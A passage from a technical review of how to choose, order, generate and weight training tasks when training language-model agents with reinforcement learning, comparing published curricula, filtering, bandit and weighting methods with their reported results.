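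The researchers made 1,012 such chains, or 3,036 problems. As a control, they collected the same number of unrelated problems of matching difficulty. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set using three schedules. One weighted the three difficulty levels equally throughout, and the other two used the following percentages of easy, medium and hard problems.

| Training steps | Sharp transitions | Gradual transitions |
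|---|---|---|
| 0–7,500 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
| 7,500–17,500 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 15 / 80 / 5 |
| 17,500–30,000 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 15 / 40 / 45 |
| 30,000–40,000 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 5 / 15 / 80 |

With both the sharp and the gradual schedule, the model solved more of the medium and hard training problems when they belonged to chains. Little of this improvement carried over to separate programming and mathematics tests, where chains helped modestly with sharp transitions and less consistently with gradual transitions or equal weights. Sancaktar and colleagues call the overall differences marginal.

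They suspect that easy problems dominate the updates when difficulties are mixed, which would fit the interference between tasks described earlier. The gradual schedule raised solve rates on the training problems, but without a matching gain on the tests. The effects may also be small because the difficulty labels came from gpt-oss-120b at a low reasoning setting. The "easy" problems were those it solved 81–91% of the time, and they may not have been easy for the much smaller Qwen model.

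The same study also tested training on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty. Easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but training on medium ones worked as well or better in the end, particularly on the medium and hard parts of the programming test. Training on hard problems alone was much slower and gave worse programming results, because rewards were scarce.

A larger experiment, with about 25,000 problems, compared easy-to-hard order with its reverse. Agents trained in easy-to-hard order learned faster and did better on easy test problems, but tended to do worse on harder ones. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave better results on medium test problems and little gain on hard ones. Starting with hard problems was slower and much less predictable, with large differences between three runs that differed only in random seed.

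Sancaktar and colleagues had expected that starting with easy problems might reduce the model's ability to explore. A model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, so it may try too few different approaches by the time it reaches the hard problems. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. The model that labelled the hard problems also solved them at least 10% of the time, so the experiment leaves out tasks with near-zero solve rates, where an easy start should matter most.

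### Starting with fewer turns

Raising the turn limit during training works as a kind of curriculum. Under a low limit, only tasks with short solutions can earn a reward, so the agent in effect learns from those first, even though the set of tasks never changes.

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScalingInter-RL, which starts training with a low limit on the agent's turns and raises it by a fixed or adjusted amount after a set number of training steps. On search tasks with a constant limit of 10 turns, the agent's reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With a constant limit of 5, training was more stable but levelled off early. The growing limit was meant to avoid both problems. With it, reward rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with either constant limit.

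The next table compares a constant limit with a growing one for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the difference in scores as a number of test tasks.

| Environment | Constant limit | Growing limit | Test tasks | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 22.0% | 26.0% | 50 | 2 |
| Deep Search (questions) | 34.0% | 38.3% | 400 | 17 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 89.0% | 91.0% | 100 | 2 |
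| BabyAI (grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% | 90 | 4 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% | 200 | 13 |

The growing limit did better in all five, which is encouraging, but several of the differences are tiny. In TextCraft it gained two points, yet the paper's own figures for GRPO with the same model there differ by six, with 89% in one place and 83% in another.

The gains on the hardest tasks are also hard to judge. In TextCraft, success on the deepest recipes rose from zero to 33%, or one task out of three. In SciWorld, ten of the thirteen extra successes came from tasks that involve finding an object, and both agents failed all five tasks on mixing chemicals.

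Lowering the turn limit differs from choosing easier tasks because each step stays as hard as before, and long tasks become impossible until the limit rises. Its main benefit may be to stop an inexperienced agent from filling its attempts with useless actions. That could make training more stable even if nothing learned from short tasks carried over to long ones. Testing this explanation would require a comparison with tasks sorted by length under a constant, generous limit, which Xi, Huang and colleagues did not run.

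### When to put easy tasks first

Starting with easy tasks makes the most sense when they share skills with the hard tasks that the agent lacks. The graph puzzles show that easy tasks don't necessarily help just because they resemble the hard ones. A short trial run on only the easy tasks is a better guide than resemblance. If the solve rate on the hard tasks doesn't change, a longer run on the same easy tasks is unlikely to help.

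Starting with easy tasks is also more useful when the agent's initial solve rate on the hard tasks is close to zero. At a solve rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight attempts already contain both successes and failures, so the agent can learn from the hard tasks directly and has little to gain from postponing them. At 0.5%, only 4% of groups are mixed, and nearly all the early attempts at hard tasks would be wasted.

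Finally, some easy tasks should stay in the mix after hard ones are introduced. If training switches entirely to hard tasks too early, the agent again receives no reward. Keeping some easy tasks helps the agent continue improving its skills and avoid forgetting them. Too large a share may slow learning on the harder tasks, as it seemed to do in the programming experiments, and no study here establishes the right amount. The sharp schedule kept 5% easy tasks and did at least as well on the tests as the gradual one. With any fixed schedule, designers also have to guess in advance when the agent will be ready to move on. Curricula based on the agent's own results are meant to avoid this problem.

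## How can training keep supplying tasks of the right difficulty?

Most curricula that adapt to the agent's results select tasks from a fixed pool. This reduces waste, but the pool can run out of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, so other methods generate new tasks during training. Most of the evidence on selection comes from single-turn mathematics and puzzles, while the most complete experiment on generating tasks used customer-service agents.

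### Discarding groups with no signal

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling. The training program samples a group of attempts at each task, discards any group in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and draws more tasks until the batch is full. In the original experiments, a full batch had 512 mathematics problems with 16 answers each.

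Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that the developers made to GRPO while training Qwen2.5-32B. The first four raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, though it might have been smaller without the other four changes.

Discarding these groups hardly changes which tasks the agent learns from, because the groups gave almost no signal. With groups of eight, a task solved 50% of the time still contributes about 18 times as much to GRPO's update as one solved 1% of the time. Dynamic sampling makes each update less noisy by filling the batch, but it doesn't favour hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) rightly criticizes dynamic sampling for steering training towards tasks of middling difficulty, but plain GRPO has the same bias.

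This takes extra attempts, but *DAPO* notes that they need not slow training much if the system spends most of its time waiting for the longest answers anyway. For agents, the extra computation can be much greater. If the agent solves each task in a pool 0.5% of the time, only about one in 25 groups of eight attempts is mixed, so each usable group takes about 200 attempts. At 15 turns per attempt, roughly the average in the *STEP* experiments on computer use, that is 3,000 turns.

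A fair test must therefore give both methods the same number of attempts, which means dynamic sampling makes fewer updates. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where to Start, How to Move*, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent calls software tools over several turns. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 100 tasks and tested each on 100 others, with three attempts per task. They also tested on three categories of task absent from training, such as conversations in which the user leaves out a necessary detail. The table gives average success in percent.

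| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | GRPO, new categories | DAPO, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 22.3 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| 4B | 23.7 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| 8B | 38.0 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 45.4 |

DAPO trailed GRPO at the two smaller model sizes and beat it at the largest, but even at that size it had no advantage on new categories. A weaker model may have more groups to discard, which would explain the reversal, but Kim and colleagues trained each model only once with each method, so the reversal could also be chance. Either way, the large gain in the mathematics experiment doesn't carry over reliably to agents with a fixed budget.

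### Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty

Dynamic sampling keeps groups with one success in 16 attempts as well as groups with eight. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested stricter limits in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Their program keeps a group only if its success rate is within a chosen range, and refills the batch as dynamic sampling does.

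Their theoretical argument is about how far the current policy is from the best one. Let D be the divergence (a measure of difference) between the initial policy and the policy that would best balance reward against the penalty for drifting, and let β be the strength of that penalty. They state that

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²),

and conclude that tasks with a solve rate of one half have the most to teach.

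The inequality is an approximation for large β. It already fails at p = 0.5 and β = 1, where D is about 0.120 and the right-hand side is 0.125. With a weaker penalty, D can be larger for hard tasks than for middling ones. At β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for a solve rate of 10% and 4.3 for a solve rate of 50%. The factor p(1 − p) in the policy gradient is a better argument for middling tasks, because it describes how fast the agent learns rather than how much it has left to learn, which is what D describes.

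The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per problem and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests.

| Success rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All groups | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3–0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

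Some of these differences are probably noise. Removing only the all-fail groups lowered the smaller model's score from 26.3% to 24.9%, and removing only the all-pass groups lowered it to 24.2%, yet removing both raised it. Groups that provide so little training signal shouldn't affect the score that much, so gaps of one or two points mean little here. The steady rise in scores as the band narrows is better evidence.

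A very narrow band also wastes good tasks. Even if the true solve rate is exactly one half, about 45% of groups of 16 fall outside the 0.4–0.6 band by chance, compared with 8% for the 0.3–0.7 band. With the narrowest band, the model beat plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many updates, but each batch took so many extra attempts that training could take longer overall, and this tradeoff would be worse for an agent.

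Filtering tasks once, before training starts, takes less compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists Kimi k1.5, Open-Reasoner-Zero and ZR1-1.5B as systems whose developers did this. Reports on other open models from the same period, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Tulu 3, describe a mixture of training tasks but pay little attention to adapting it as the model improves, according to *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

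In the filtering experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model, selecting problems in advance by that model's own success rate gave an average of 26.3%, the same as no filtering. Using a stronger model's success rate gave 28.4%, which was below the best result from filtering during training.

### A target difficulty that moves with the agent

AdaRFT, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, avoids discarding attempts by predicting which problems will be suitable. Each problem gets a fixed difficulty score from 0 to 100, equal to the percentage of 128 attempts that a separate mathematics model failed. The training program keeps a target difficulty, T, and fills each batch with the problems whose scores are closest to it. After each batch it updates the target:

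T(new) = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (R − 0.5)).

R is the batch's average reward, and the program keeps T, the target difficulty, between the lowest and highest difficulty scores. The tanh function limits how much the target can change at once. The target rises by 19 points if the model solves 70% of a batch and stays the same if it solves half.

Shi and colleagues trained two models on each of three sets of 10,000 problems: one mostly easy, one mostly hard and one evenly spread. They used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. Averaged over the six cases, accuracy after 100 steps was

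- 41.2% with problems in random order,
- 41.4% with very easy and very hard problems removed beforehand,
- 41.0% with a fixed easy-to-hard schedule, and
- 43.4% with AdaRFT.

AdaRFT came first in all six cases, and training in random order took 13 to 43 extra steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT had reached partway through. The fixed schedule did no better than random order, in line with the earlier results on task order. The benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting difficulty to the model, not from starting with easy problems.

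Scoring difficulty takes a lot of compute, since 10,000 problems at 128 attempts each require 1.28 million attempts. Shi and colleagues found that 64 attempts per problem usually gave nearly the same score. They also found that a language model's difficulty estimates could be used instead, although these correlated only weakly with success rates (−0.32).

The method also assumes that problems hard for one model are hard for another, and that their ranking by difficulty stays the same during training. The ranking stayed fairly stable in the school mathematics experiments described earlier. It may be less stable for agents, whose tasks can be hard for different reasons, such as a missing fact or a long chain of steps.

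Another weakness is that a batch average of 50% doesn't guarantee useful groups. The agent might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never. AdaRFT would then leave the target difficulty unchanged, even though no group gave the agent anything to learn from.

### Choosing categories by their recent results

If tasks fall into categories, such as difficulty levels or subjects, the training program can learn which categories are currently useful. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In training, how useful each category is also changes as the agent learns.

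Adaptive task selection is older than language-model agents. Graves and colleagues used bandit algorithms to choose training tasks for neural networks in 2017, and *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) returned to the game levels from which the agent seemed to have the most left to learn. The main question for any such method is how to measure a task's value for training. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses how far a category's validation accuracy rises above its own moving average, which measures progress directly but requires regular testing.

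Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use a number that GRPO computes anyway, the average size of the advantages regardless of sign. For a task with solve rate p and a reward of 0 or 1, its expected value in large groups is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at one half. After each step, the program updates the score Q of each category c that it sampled:

Q(new) = α × r(c) + (1 − α) × Q(old).

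r(c) is the latest average, and α sets how quickly the program forgets old results. It then samples categories with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). A low temperature τ concentrates practice on the highest-scoring category. If the model solves three categories 90%, 50% and 5% of the time, their scores settle near 0.60, 1.00 and 0.44, and with τ = 0.2 they get about 11%, 84% and 5% of the practice.

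This measure is zero for a category in which the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but not for one in which it solves each task about half the time. AdaRFT's batch average doesn't distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues trained two models on three kinds of puzzle and tested them on a harder level than any in training. Across the six combinations of model and puzzle, average accuracy was 43.3% when a bandit chose the training puzzles, 40.0% with random order and 36.6% with a fixed easy-to-hard order. The bandit beat random order in four of the six. It chose mostly easy puzzles at first and later moved to harder ones, although difficulty is not part of its selection rule.

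Large advantages don't always lead to improvement, though. An agent can be stuck at a solve rate of one half, and the bandit will keep sending it back. Yu and colleagues therefore add a measure of progress. For each category, PAC fits a straight line to the average reward over recent steps and divides its slope by the sum of the sizes of all the categories' slopes. The usefulness of a category is then

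u = (1 + relative slope) × average size of the advantages.

If two categories have equal advantages but only one is improving, the improving one scores twice as high. PAC picks categories by Thompson sampling: it draws a random value from its current estimate of each category's usefulness and chooses the category with the highest value. Uncertain estimates vary more from draw to draw, so PAC keeps trying categories whose usefulness is still unclear.

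The next table shows scores averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations of about one point. The mixed setting combines mathematics, programming and logic puzzles.

| Setting and model | Random order | Self-Evolving Curriculum | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3B | 25.5% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Puzzles, 7B | 33.1% | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| Mixed, 7B | 43.5% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| Mixed, 32B | 55.6% | 57.8% | 60.0% |

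On the puzzles, the older bandit beat random order by only about a point. In the mixed setting with the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the logic score from 64.0% to 85.1%, but the score on one mathematics test fell from 72.7% to 53.5%. PAC did slightly better on logic and scored 73.4% on the mathematics test. With the larger model, however, the older bandit scored well above random order on the same mathematics test, so it doesn't always lower mathematics scores.

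The progress term gives a category less practice when its success rate is falling, which may be when it needs more. Schaul and colleagues' warning about curricula that favour recent improvement applies here too. PAC would also need a lot of data from each category to estimate how fast the success rate is changing, and an agent that makes a few hundred slow attempts per update, on tasks that seldom succeed, may not provide enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that sparser rewards might require a different estimator.

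### Stale estimates and forgotten tasks

Any rule for selecting tasks depends on difficulty estimates that go out of date as the model learns. *AdaCuRL* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one round of training changed a pool of mathematics problems with images. In the largest of five collections, the number of problems that the model solved at least four times out of five rose from 3,880 to 9,968, while the number it solved at most once fell from 25,678 to 19,221. Selecting tasks by the old labels would have wasted attempts on thousands of problems that had become easy and left out thousands that were no longer too hard.

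AdaCuRL sorts problems into a few buckets by difficulty and adds the next bucket when the model is ready. It tracks readiness with a competence score, cs, which starts at 0 and changes after every 512 samples:

cs(new) = cs + (r − 0.5) × max(1 − cs, 0.5).

r is the average reward on the newest bucket. With four buckets, the second joins when the score reaches 0.25. If the model solves 70% of the first bucket, its score goes to 0.20 and then 0.36, so the second bucket joins after two rounds.

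Earlier buckets stay in the training set to guard against forgetting. When the 3-billion-parameter model attempted an old problem again, the average reward across its group of attempts was lower than before in 1,048 of 5,528 cases. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of forgetting, but chance alone would produce many such drops. If a model's chance of solving a problem stayed at one half, a second group of eight attempts would have fewer successes than the first about 40% of the time.

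A direct comparison gives better evidence. Training on only the newest bucket lowered the average mathematics score from 43.8% to 41.7% for that model, and from 32.3% to 31.1% for a text-only model. A second round of training with new difficulty estimates raised the first model's score by a further 1.4 points.

If training keeps old tasks, the agent uses up attempts on tasks it will mostly solve. A compromise that takes fewer attempts is to retest each dropped task occasionally and bring it back if the agent has started to fail. Bae and colleagues' online filter similarly always tries the least-visited problems next, so it never drops a problem permanently. This also gives the agent another chance at problems that used to be too hard.

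### Writing new tasks during training

All these methods run out of useful tasks if the agent has mastered part of the pool and never solves the rest. A generator can then write tasks of intermediate difficulty. An early example is WebRL, a 2024 system for training web agents. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes it as a curriculum in which agents create new tasks from their own earlier attempts.

Other systems use self-play, in which the model sets tasks for itself. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Agent0 in this group, since each has a model propose problems at a difficulty it can learn from. A related system for tool use has the model write code that checks each task. Self-play doesn't require a stronger model to write the tasks. But a customer-service task has many parts that must be consistent, including the shop's rules, the customer's records and the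 correct outcome, and a weak model may get some of them wrong.

In SENTINEL, a large open model called Kimi K3 writes the tasks and plays the customer. The agents in training are smaller Qwen models that have first learned from successful examples. Their tasks are set in a bank with 698 policy documents or in the retail and airline settings of τ²-Bench. After each group of eight attempts at a task, the training program sorts the task into one of three states.

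- **Mastered:** all eight attempts succeeded. Kimi K3 writes a harder variant that tests the same rule but makes the mistake more tempting. If the agent can work out a savings rate, for example, the next customer's balance might drop below the threshold for half the month while the customer insists on the full rate.
- **Never solved:** the agent has failed at least two full groups without a single success. Kimi K3 reads the failed attempts, finds the step that went wrong, and writes an easier task containing only that step. Once the agent masters it, harder variants lead back towards the original.
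- **Partly solved:** everything else. Kimi K3 sorts the failures by type of mistake and writes new tasks, with new customers, in which the same mistake could occur.

It also writes an occasional task about rules that no training task has covered.

In one partly solved task, a customer with three bank accounts wanted the agent to check a month of cash-machine fees. The accounts contained nine errors, and the agent passed only one of its first eight attempts. It usually found most of them but missed one, such as a $15 charge on a $400 foreign withdrawal that should have been $12.

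Kimi K3 wrote a similar task in which the customer points out an obvious error, a $3 fee charged twice, and then asks for a full check. An agent that stops after fixing that error fails. The trained agent passed five to seven of eight attempts per group on the new task and had mastered it by step 44. On the original task, it passed five of eight attempts in the next group and four in the one after that. By step 42 it passed only two, after a different mistake had appeared, but the drop could be chance with so few attempts.

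### How SENTINEL checks and chooses its tasks

A new task has to pass several checks before the agent sees it.

1. Kimi K3 searches the policy documents for the rules that decide the case and quotes them. In the banking setting, a program confirms that each quotation appears in the documents word for word.
2. It writes the customer's records, the customer's instructions and the correct sequence of actions.
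3. A program runs those actions in a fresh copy of the environment. Every tool call must work, and the agent must be able to find every account number or other identifier that it needs. If anything fails, Kimi K3 gets the error and tries to repair the task.
4. In a separate review, Kimi K3 checks the task against the full policy and rejects it if more than one outcome would be correct.

By step 45 of the banking run, 97 of 114 proposed tasks had passed, and the agent had trained on 78 of them.

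The program uses a bandit to decide which kind of task to request next. A new task counts as a hit once it produces a mixed group, and as a miss if it produces an all-pass group or two groups with no mix. For each kind of task, with h hits and m misses among its recent tasks, the estimated hit rate is

(h + 2) / (h + m + 4).

Ninety per cent of requests follow these rates. The rest are spread evenly across the kinds of task, so a kind that has recently missed is still requested sometimes. Among the finished tasks, the program favours those the agent solves about half the time, and it drops generated tasks the agent has mastered.

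### Where the extra signal came from

The baseline in these experiments was GRPO on the original tasks with the same settings, including dynamic sampling, so the comparison tests whether adding new tasks helps more than only selecting from a fixed pool. The table shows the percentage of all groups that fell into each class during training.

| Setting | Method | All-pass | Mixed | All-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
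| Banking | GRPO | 20.1 | 57.7 | 22.2 |
| Banking | SENTINEL | 17.4 | 61.2 | 21.5 |
| Retail | GRPO | 41.0 | 56.6 | 2.4 |
| Retail | SENTINEL | 33.1 | 64.1 | 2.8 |
| Airline | GRPO | 45.3 | 43.0 | 11.8 |
| Airline | SENTINEL | 32.3 | 56.7 | 11.0 |

SENTINEL produced more mixed groups in all three settings, mostly by reducing the share of all-pass groups. The share of all-fail groups hardly changed. So SENTINEL mainly reduced wasted training on tasks the agents had already mastered, and these results give little evidence that it helped them solve tasks that were too hard for them. The agents had already learned from examples, so they faced fewer such tasks than an untrained agent would. The results could be quite different in a task pool where most groups fail.

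The trained agents also did better on separate test tasks. The last column converts the gain over GRPO into a number of successful trials.

| Setting and model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SENTINEL | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 27B | 48.3% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 6 of 120 |
| Banking, 9B | 39.2% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 3 of 120 |
| Retail, 4B | 75.8% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 4 of 120 |
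| Airline, 4B | 68.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% | 4 of 80 |

The gains are encouragingly consistent, but each is small. The trials repeat only 20 or 40 test tasks per setting, and each agent's score comes from the saved version that did best on those same tasks. For the larger banking model, imitating successful examples had already raised the score from 25.0% to 48.3%, far more than either form of reinforcement learning added.

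In three of the four settings, the trained agent beat Kimi K3 itself, which scored 53.3% in banking. A model can apparently write useful tasks that it couldn't reliably solve, because it has the relevant rules in front of it while writing, whereas the agent has to find them during a conversation with a customer who may argue.

### Which new tasks helped

Wang and colleagues also trained the larger banking model on several other sets of tasks.

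| Training tasks | Test score |
|---|---|
| Original tasks only (GRPO) | 55.8% |
| Full SENTINEL | 60.8% |
| New tasks from partly solved ones only | 60.0% |
| New tasks written without seeing the agent's attempts | 55.8% |
| New tasks written once, before training | 56.7% |
| New tasks from an earlier SENTINEL run, all available from the start | 56.7% |
| 100 synthetic tasks not based on the agent's failures | 57.5% |
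| 486 synthetic tasks not based on the agent's failures | 58.3% |

Creating new tasks only from partly solved ones scored within 0.8 points of the full method, a difference of one success in 120 trials. The easier variants, harder variants and exploratory tasks therefore added almost nothing measurable to the score. Easier variants were often still too hard. Of the 14 that the agent tried, it failed every attempt in the first group on six, and only eight ever produced a group with both successes and failures. Of the 36 tasks created from partly solved ones, 28 produced such a mixed group.

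The easier variants may still have helped. Without them, 32.2% of groups on generated tasks failed completely, compared with 24.9% in the full method. But this experiment is only weak evidence that breaking hard tasks into easier ones helps an agent that never solves the hard ones.

The rest of the table suggests that new tasks have to match the agent's current mistakes. When Kimi K3 wrote tasks without reading any of the agent's attempts, the test score was no better than GRPO's. Tasks written before training became less useful as the agent mastered the easier ones and the program retired them, which left the harder ones. Late in that run, every attempt failed in 49.3% of groups on the remaining tasks, compared with 23.3% for SENTINEL's new tasks. Reusing tasks from an earlier run caused a similar problem because many of them suited a more advanced agent.

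Methods that generate the whole training set in advance can't adjust the tasks' difficulty as the model improves. *AgentFrontier* (2025), for instance, aims its synthetic tasks at the edge of a model's ability. When the model attempted 300 of them eight times each, it failed many at first but solved them at least once. Such tasks are a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but they won't stay at the edge for long.

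The ranking of the weaker alternatives is less certain. Their scores range from 55.8% to 58.3%, a difference of only three successes in 120, which is too small to conclude that unrelated synthetic tasks are better than tasks based on the agent's failures and written before training.

### When a generated task is wrong

Task generators can produce impossible tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, a 2021 study of agents in computer-generated games, found that its agents never scored on a few per cent of the test tasks. On inspection, all of these were impossible. Most required the agent to control another player, and in one a rare physics bug had put an object out of reach. *Kinetix* (2024), which generates physics puzzles, removes trivial ones by checking whether doing nothing solves them. It has no equally simple test for impossible puzzles, so it relies on the curriculum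 to filter them out.

Running a known solution, as SENTINEL does, catches many impossible tasks. It doesn't catch a solution that runs without errors but breaks the rules, or a checker that rejects other correct solutions. Wang and colleagues found both problems in the original banking tasks when they examined 2,572 failed attempts. One tool for closing an account accepted an optional reason and saved it in the database. The reference solutions gave no reason, so any agent that gave one failed. In another task, the reference solution opened a savings account that paid less interest than one the customer was entitled to. The researchers corrected these faults before comparing methods.

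A badly scored task can appear to have the right difficulty, whereas an impossible task is fairly easy to spot because every attempt fails. If two actions are equally acceptable but the checker recognizes only one, an agent that chooses between them at random will pass about half the time. A method that selects mixed groups will then favour the task, and training will teach the agent to prefer one acceptable action for no reason. SENTINEL's reviewer is meant to reject tasks with more than one correct outcome, but it is the same model that wrote the tasks and may repeat its own misreading. A person could check a sample of the tasks that the program selects most often, reading some of the failed attempts to see whether the agent was wrong.

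## Can hard tasks be given more weight or more attempts?

A training program can favour hard tasks without changing the task pool, either by making their successes count for more in the update or by giving them more attempts. In one experiment, extra weight on hard tasks stopped a software agent from improving faster on easier tasks than on hard ones. The evidence for extra attempts comes from single-turn mathematics. With either approach, the agent still can't learn from a task it never solves.

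### Weights that favour hard tasks

Difficulty weighting multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantage by a factor c(p) that depends on the task's solve rate:

A = c(p) × (r − p).

r is the attempt's reward, and the program estimates p from the group. The factor also changes the speed at which a task's log-odds rise, from p(1 − p) to c(p) × p(1 − p). If c(p) is larger for harder tasks, the fastest improvement shifts from half-solved tasks to harder ones.

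*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed MaxRL, a method that multiplies each task's gradient by 1/p, where p is the task's solve rate. This amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of the solve rate instead of the average solve rate. An improvement from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 50% to 100%, which would count fifty times as much in the plain average.

Decugis and colleagues introduced a family of milder factors, called Power α:

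c(p) = (1 − p)^(α − 1).

With α = 1, this is Dr. GRPO. With a larger α, improvement is fastest at a solve rate of 1/(1 + α), which is one third for α = 2.

Another option is to maximize pass@k directly. Barakat and colleagues give the factor for pass@k training as k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which is close to zero for tasks that the agent nearly always solves, because making them more reliable hardly changes pass@k. Apart from the constant k, this is Power α with α = k, so Power α = 2 is in effect pass@2 training. MaxRL belongs to the same family. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its gradient as a mixture of pass@k gradients:

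∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The table below compares the same two tasks, with solve rates of 50% and 1%. The last two columns show the first task's speed of improvement divided by the second's, so a figure below 1 means the hard task improves faster.

| Method | c(p) | Fastest at | Speed ratio, very large groups | Speed ratio, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
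| Power α = 2 | 1 − p | 33% | 13 | 15 |
| Pass@8 training | 8(1 − p)⁷ | 11% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MaxRL | 1/p | near 0% | 0.5 | 7 |

In very large groups, MaxRL makes the hard task improve twice as fast as the half-solved one. In groups of eight, the half-solved task improves seven times as fast as the hard one. At a solve rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, and MaxRL's update is zero in the rest. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that MaxRL in effect includes pass@k terms only up to the number of attempts. With eight attempts, it therefore can't give weight to an ability that shows up only over hundreds. Decugis and colleagues calculate that, for solve rates between 5% and 50%, MaxRL with groups of eight behaves much like Power α with α = 2.7.

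Pass@8 training favours the hard task even in groups of eight, but it wastes most attempts. The version Decugis and colleagues tested uses only groups with exactly one success, which make up about 7% of groups at a solve rate of 1% and 3% at a solve rate of 50%.

Extra weight also makes learning noisier. When one of eight attempts at the 1% task succeeds, MaxRL gives that attempt an advantage of 7, compared with 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. The agent learns the task in rare, large steps, each based on a single attempt. If that attempt succeeded by a lucky guess, the update reinforces the guess.

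### Results for the software agent

Power α = 2 and MaxRL are the two weightings that largely preserved the slope of the software agent's pass@k curve. The slope stayed at its original 0.39 with Power α = 2 and fell to 0.37 with MaxRL, compared with 0.34 under Dr. GRPO. A fairly mild weighting was therefore enough to stop the easier tasks from improving more than the harder ones.

Dr. GRPO can still do better when attempts are few, because its larger overall improvement can outweigh its flatter curve. Suppose Dr. GRPO left 10% fewer tasks unsolved after one attempt than Power α = 2 did. With slopes of 0.34 for Dr. GRPO and 0.39 for Power α = 2, Power α = 2 would catch up at about eight attempts. The weighting is most useful to someone who can make several attempts at a task and can tell which one succeeded.

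### A weighting that follows the agent's progress

Decugis and colleagues argue that no fixed weighting suits a whole training run. Early on, hard tasks are where the agent has most to learn. Later, many of the tasks still unsolved are broken or out of reach, and a fixed preference for hard tasks spends more and more of each update on them. Their proposed method, FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy), changes the exponent α as training proceeds:

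α = (1 − p̂) / p̂,

where p̂ is a running average of the solve rate over recent batches. This puts the fastest improvement at the current average. If the agent solves 25% of its attempts, α is 3 and hard tasks get extra weight. At 50%, α is 1 and the weighting is the same as Dr. GRPO's. At 75%, α is one third, and easy tasks improve fastest. For the two example tasks, the speed ratio in large groups goes from about 6 to 25 and then to 40. In the second half of a successful run, FADE thus favours easy tasks more strongly than Dr. GRPO does.

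FADE also adjusts how much failures count. The full advantage is

A = (1 − r̄)^(α − 1) × (r − r̄), divided by δ if the attempt failed.

r̄ is the group's average reward, and δ equals 1 + H − H*, kept between 0.3 and 1. H is the recent entropy of the model's text and H* is a target. When the text becomes more predictable than the target, δ falls below 1 and failures count for more, up to about 3.3 times as much. This discourages the model from settling on a few familiar solutions.

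The main tests used LiveCodeBench, a set of single-turn programming problems. The table gives scores in percent for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Method | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Pass@8 training | 33.8 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Power α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
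| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE came first in every column, though its lead over Dr. GRPO was much smaller for the larger model. On an earlier edition of the same benchmark, Power α = 2 matched or slightly beat FADE for the smaller model. The researchers evaluated each method at its best point in training, which for the smaller model came after about 20,000 steps with Dr. GRPO, 30,000 with FADE and 50,000 with Power α = 2. Of all the weightings they tried, those that peak at solve rates between 25% and 40% gave the best pass@100, so focusing on moderately hard problems apparently worked better than focusing on the hardest ones.

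Decugis and colleagues did not test FADE on the software agent. That agent solved 44% of its training tasks at the start, so FADE would have given hard tasks slightly more weight than usual at first and less than usual for most of the run.

### More attempts for hard tasks

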